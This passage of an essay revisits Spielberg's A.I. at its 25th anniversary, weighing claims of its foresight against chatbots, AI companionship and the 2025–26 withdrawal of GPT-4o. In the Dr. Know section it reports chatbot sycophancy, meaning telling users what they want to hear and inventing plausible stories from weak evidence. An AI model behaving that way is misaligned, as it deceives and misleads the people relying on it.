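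The Flesh Fair crowd is wrong to believe that mechas don't plead for their lives. Other mechas plead in a conversational tone as the showmen load them into the cannons, and one asks another to disconnect his pain circuits, but the show goes on. David differs in that he looks and screams like a boy. The film's viewers are not much more consistent than the crowd. Bright Lights Film Journal notes that they barely respond when a worker at the fair looks for Teddy's off-switch, but are gripped when David is in danger.

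Gamez explains why watching David for longer would not have shown whether he was conscious. People can infer consciousness from one another's behaviour because they assume that they are all built in much the same way. A robot could say "I am conscious" because of a single line of code, a biological brain or a chatbot trained on huge amounts of data, and some of these are far less likely than others to be conscious. To find out about David, the spectators would have had to measure the physical states inside him and apply a theory that links them to conscious states. This partly answers Harnad's remark that people are in the same position with one another. People cannot prove that others feel, but their assumed similarity gives them a reason to believe it, which they do not have for David.

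The crowd may still have been right to spare David. If he feels nothing, the spectators lose only a little entertainment. If he does feel, then destroying him is, as Gamez says of the mechas generally, similar to killing people or animals for show. That is a good reason to stop even without knowing whether he feels, and it applies equally to the mechas the crowd had already watched being destroyed.

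Rosenbaum intensely disliked the Flesh Fair scene because everyone in the mob is working-class, which he thought excused the middle class and the wealthy. But the Swintons have a more respectable way to destroy mechas. Henry wanted to send David back to Cybertronics, where he would have been destroyed without a crowd to hear him plead.

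## What the film foresaw and what it did not

The film returned to cinemas on May 8, 2026, and turned twenty-five on June 29. Many writers who revisited it that spring and summer called it prescient. Some meant that it foresaw a technology, some that it foresaw how people would behave, and some only that it raised a question before anyone had a practical need to answer it. A film could do any one of these without the others, so each claim needs different evidence.

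### The technology

Sexton (2026) reviewed the re-release for the New Statesman in *When Steven Spielberg predicted AI* and concluded that Spielberg had foreseen "almost nothing related to what is happening now", because he thought the film was more a fairy tale about childhood than science fiction. He still considered it among Spielberg's best.

The Irish Times (2024) complained that the film leaves out the internet and the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good had posited in 1965. Siegler, who writes the technology site Spyglass, noted that it also lacks smartphones, though he thought its themes held up well. David and Joe have to walk into a shop to look something up. Gizmodo's 2025 review, *Does Steven Spielberg's 'AI: Artificial Intelligence' Play Differently Today?*, found the film's robots still far beyond anything that exists. The reviewer was also puzzled that the most advanced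 robot in the world cannot grasp that Pinocchio isn't real, which any current chatbot could have explained to him. The film splits knowledge and affection between Dr. Know and David, whereas people who confide in ChatGPT get facts and warmth from the same program.

Imprinting also looks wrong as engineering. A week after the film opened, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that nobody would make the first working version of a new machine impossible to reprogram. In *AI, Hollywood Style* (2001), he called permanent imprinting a fairy-tale idea wrapped awkwardly around a high-technology theme. Gizmodo's reviewer made much the same complaint twenty-four years later.

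The drowned coastlines are a better candidate for foresight. But an anniversary article from Bangor University describes them as a response to the public debate about global warming in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the film extended a warning that scientists had already given. The film's one plain error, which Reichert pointed out, is that the Twin Towers still stand above the water in its future Manhattan. They fell less than eleven weeks after the film opened. Most of its other details cannot be checked yet, because it is set in the twenty-second century, which is still some seventy-five years away.

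### Dr. Know

Even some doubters make an exception for the Dr. Know scene. Gizmodo's reviewer thought it was the only scene that seems truer now than in 2001, and described Dr. Know as basically ChatGPT in its highest form. Joe Berkowitz's Fast Company column, *25 years ago, this scene from Steven Spielberg's 'A.I.' predicted the collapse* (2026), is built around the scene.

In the scene, David and Joe pay a small fee to question Dr. Know, an animated hologram that looks like Einstein and sorts answers into categories. David starts with Flat Fact, and Dr. Know tells him about a flower and a business that are both called Blue Fairy. He then tries Fairy Tale and learns what the Blue Fairy does in *Pinocchio*. Both answers are correct, but David still doesn't know where to find her. Joe asks Dr. Know to combine Fairy Tale with Flat Fact, and Dr. Know says that the Blue Fairy is waiting "at the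 end of the world."

Berkowitz connects this answer to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He argues that chatbots adapt to each user, learn to anticipate the answer that person wants, and will make up a plausible story from weak evidence. He thinks David accepts the story because his wish for Monica's love matters more to him than evidence, and he sees the same thing in people who believe, without hard evidence, that the 2020 American election was rigged.

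This description fits David but not Dr. Know. A sycophantic chatbot gives a false answer because the user would like it, whereas Hobby's team planted Dr. Know's answer to bring David to their offices in Manhattan, as Goertzel noted in 2001. David happens to like the answer, but that is not its purpose. The nearest present-day equivalent would be a company secretly altering its chatbot's answers for its own purposes, which is a different worry from the one in the column. Dr. Know also keeps facts and stories apart until a customer asks for a mixture, so it separates them more carefully than the chatbots Berkowitz describes.

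The scene may also not have needed much foresight. Goertzel called Dr. Know "a kind of search engine" with a hologram for an interface, and people had been using search engines since the 1990s. The scene fits the technology of both 2001 and 2026 because people use both to get answers to questions.

### Attachment to machines

The case for the film's foresight is stronger on human behaviour than on technology. The Bangor University article says the film anticipated "the human desire to find companionship, meaning and connection through machines." It also says the film did not accurately predict ChatGPT, and that today's systems, unlike David, do not experience loneliness, desire or love.

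In Salon's *Steven Spielberg's "A.I. Artificial Intelligence" foretold our solitude*, Coleman Spilde (2026) argues that the story seemed preposterous in 2001, when no self-respecting person would have treated a robot as human, but that people now talk to chatbots as if they were people and even form romantic relationships with them. He quotes LaSalle as evidence of the earlier attitude. LaSalle wrote that no parodist could devise anything "more precious, more shallow or more patently ridiculous" than the ending, but he was complaining about its sentimentality, not doubting that people would grow fond of machines. Ebert's argument about projection already assumed that they would, so he and the film were both right about this without needing to foresee anything.

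*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in sixteen countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, those who had used it as a companion were more likely to give the companionship a medium rating than a high or low one. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

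Spilde's larger claim is that "AI chatbots merely fuel our isolation." The survey neither confirms nor refutes this. About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so the generation as a whole does not appear isolated. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not say whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both.

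In the film, Cybertronics sells an artificial child to lonely adults, but many of the people who now confide in machines are children. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children turn to chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. The film's closest parallel to these chatbots is Teddy, a robotic toy bear.

Treating the film as a warning about chatbots has a deeper problem. Spilde thinks people give machines the care they should give one another. He also thinks David is effectively a real child, and that Monica fails him because her empathy runs out when he needs it. If he is right about David and Monica, her mistake was to give a machine too little love, and the film is a warning against the opposite of what worries Spilde. He tries to resolve this by saying that David is not a stand-in for ChatGPT but represents the harm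 people do by personifying technology. It is hard to see how David can represent that if he really is a person.

Sexton's reading is more consistent. He concludes that, so far as the film is about AI, it embraces AI rather than warning against it. He quotes Maitland, who said Kubrick believed that computers were the future and would become intelligent, including emotionally. According to Maitland, "The film was intended to make us love them."

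### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best evidence that people can grieve for a machine comes from the removal of GPT-4o, which neither Spilde nor Berkowitz mentions. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. In August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

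Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest over GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, twice the share that mentioned relying on it for work. One user, who called the model Rui, said of its replacement, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not having a chance to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English comments, includes one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

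These users were unusual. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief. When OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many had liked it, since selecting it took extra effort by then, but it suggests that intense attachment was rare.

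In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said that complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it could therefore retire GPT-4o. It did so on February 13, 2026. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called this a breach of trust. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already making their own substitutes. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

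The film reverses these roles. David is bound to Monica for life, and she leaves him. With GPT-4o, users were in David's position: they became attached, and a company then changed or removed the model. Imprinting, the premise Goertzel found absurd as engineering, makes it impossible for Cybertronics to replace David's personality overnight, so Monica never has to fear what has hurt companion users most.

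The company gets little attention in the film. Rosenbaum suggested in 2024 that one of Spielberg's faults was failing to confront Professor Hobby's villainy. The #keep4o users did confront OpenAI, and one told its chief executive, Sam Altman, "This feels cruel, Sam". David has better grounds for complaint than any of them, but he appeals to the Blue Fairy instead. Much of the users' anger was about their rights as customers. Lai found that 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others.

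The film foresaw the intensity of the attachment and the refusal to accept a replacement. Users' home-made versions of GPT-4o recall the re-created Monica of the last act. But the film did not foresee that people would become attached to a machine, or that the company that made it would withdraw it.

### Goertzel's forecast

Some writers credit the film only with raising questions, which is the most modest claim and probably the safest. The Bangor University article describes several of these questions as becoming part of everyday life, including what responsibilities creators have towards intelligent technology. *25 Jahre "A.I."* (2026), an anniversary piece by the German news agency dpa, repeated the old complaint about sentimentality, calling the film extremely mawkish, but also called it worth seeing and its questions very relevant in 2026.

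Any story about a lasting question will look timely sooner or later, so a prediction made in 2001 is better evidence of the film's foresight than a later judgment. Goertzel saw that year that the film's question would become practical. Writing about the scene in which Monica abandons David, he observed that she believes David is alive while the rest of the family thinks of him as a machine. He called this "a real dilemma that we'll face in the future" and thought it would probably arise well before anyone could build a body like David's. Some people would feel that a program was conscious and others would not, and one person might be incensed at another's plan to delete it. He doubted that such disputes would ever become as heated as those over abortion or genetic engineering, since programs are only bits and bytes.

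Much of what Goertzel imagined has happened. The programs came before the bodies, which nobody could have learned from the film. Some #keep4o users begged OpenAI not to kill GPT-4o, while a member of the company's technical staff, in a post that Wu quotes, called the model insufficiently aligned and added, "I hope it dies soon." This closely resembles the quarrel Goertzel imagined, although it was between a company and its customers rather than two people, one of whom owned the program. The resemblance is weaker on consciousness, because many of the protesters mourned a companion or missed a good tool without saying that it was conscious. So far, Goertzel's guess that feelings would be less intense than over abortion also looks right.

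The film prompted Goertzel's forecast but did not make it. Still, the forecast is evidence that the film presented the question clearly enough for a viewer to see where it was heading. His review is dated July 6, 2001, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. He was also not flattering a film he loved, since he left the cinema feeling rather sick and called the last ten or fifteen minutes "simply unforgivably, unendurably bad."

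In his 2024 essay, Rosenbaum suggests that doubts about the future may be more useful than accurate prophecies, which is why he ranks *Nineteen Eighty-Four* above *Brave New World*. He adds that global warming and artificial intelligence are confirming many of the doubts the film raised. His admiration for the film does not depend on its predictions coming true, and chatbots did not prompt it, since he had already rated the film a masterpiece in his July 2001 review.

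### Hindsight and selection

The number of articles about the film in 2026 is poor evidence of a change in critical opinion, because they were written for particular occasions. Sexton was reviewing a re-release. Spilde and Berkowitz wrote for the anniversary, and *It's been 25 years since 'A.I. Artificial Intelligence'* (Spry, 2026) appeared on the day itself. The film's title also gave editors an obvious angle. The New Statesman put the headline "When Steven Spielberg predicted AI" on a review that found he had predicted almost nothing.

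There are also many films about artificial intelligence, and some were bound to resemble whatever came next. *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with an operating system he talks to, is a much closer match for a chatbot. *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind 'Her,' Warns of 'Manipulative' AI Chatbot Design* (Yildirim, 2026) calls it near-prophetic, but notes that Altman referred to it when he announced GPT-4o and that it arguably inspired ChatGPT. If it did, part of the resemblance is imitation. Nobody seems to have modelled a product on David, which counts slightly in Spielberg's favour.

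Few of these writers were changing a verdict they had published in 2001. The reviewer in Cinema Sugar's *'A.I. Artificial Intelligence' paints a bleak picture of humanity and parenthood* (2026) had not seen the film since its release. The clearest change of mind was by Gizmodo's reviewer, for whom the arrival of real chatbots made the film worse. This reviewer had found it "profound and brilliant" when it came out but in 2025 found it "messy and underwhelming", partly because it keeps raising ideas about AI and then dropping them. For instance, Hobby reveals that David is the first robot to pursue a dream of his own, and the story moves straight on.

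Reichert was already calling the film "downright prophetic" in 2010, before the current chatbots, citing global warming, rich countries walling themselves off against migrants, and advances in robotics. He did not think its worth lay in its accuracy, however. The Flesh Fair has been especially easy to compare to current politics. Reichert's essay likens it to a rally for Donald Trump or Sarah Palin, in a line that someone may have updated after 2010, and Berkowitz likens it to the present opposition to data centres. Reichert also thought the film was unlikely to be reconsidered wholesale, because its admirers and detractors had already argued so hard that each side would only hold its position more firmly.
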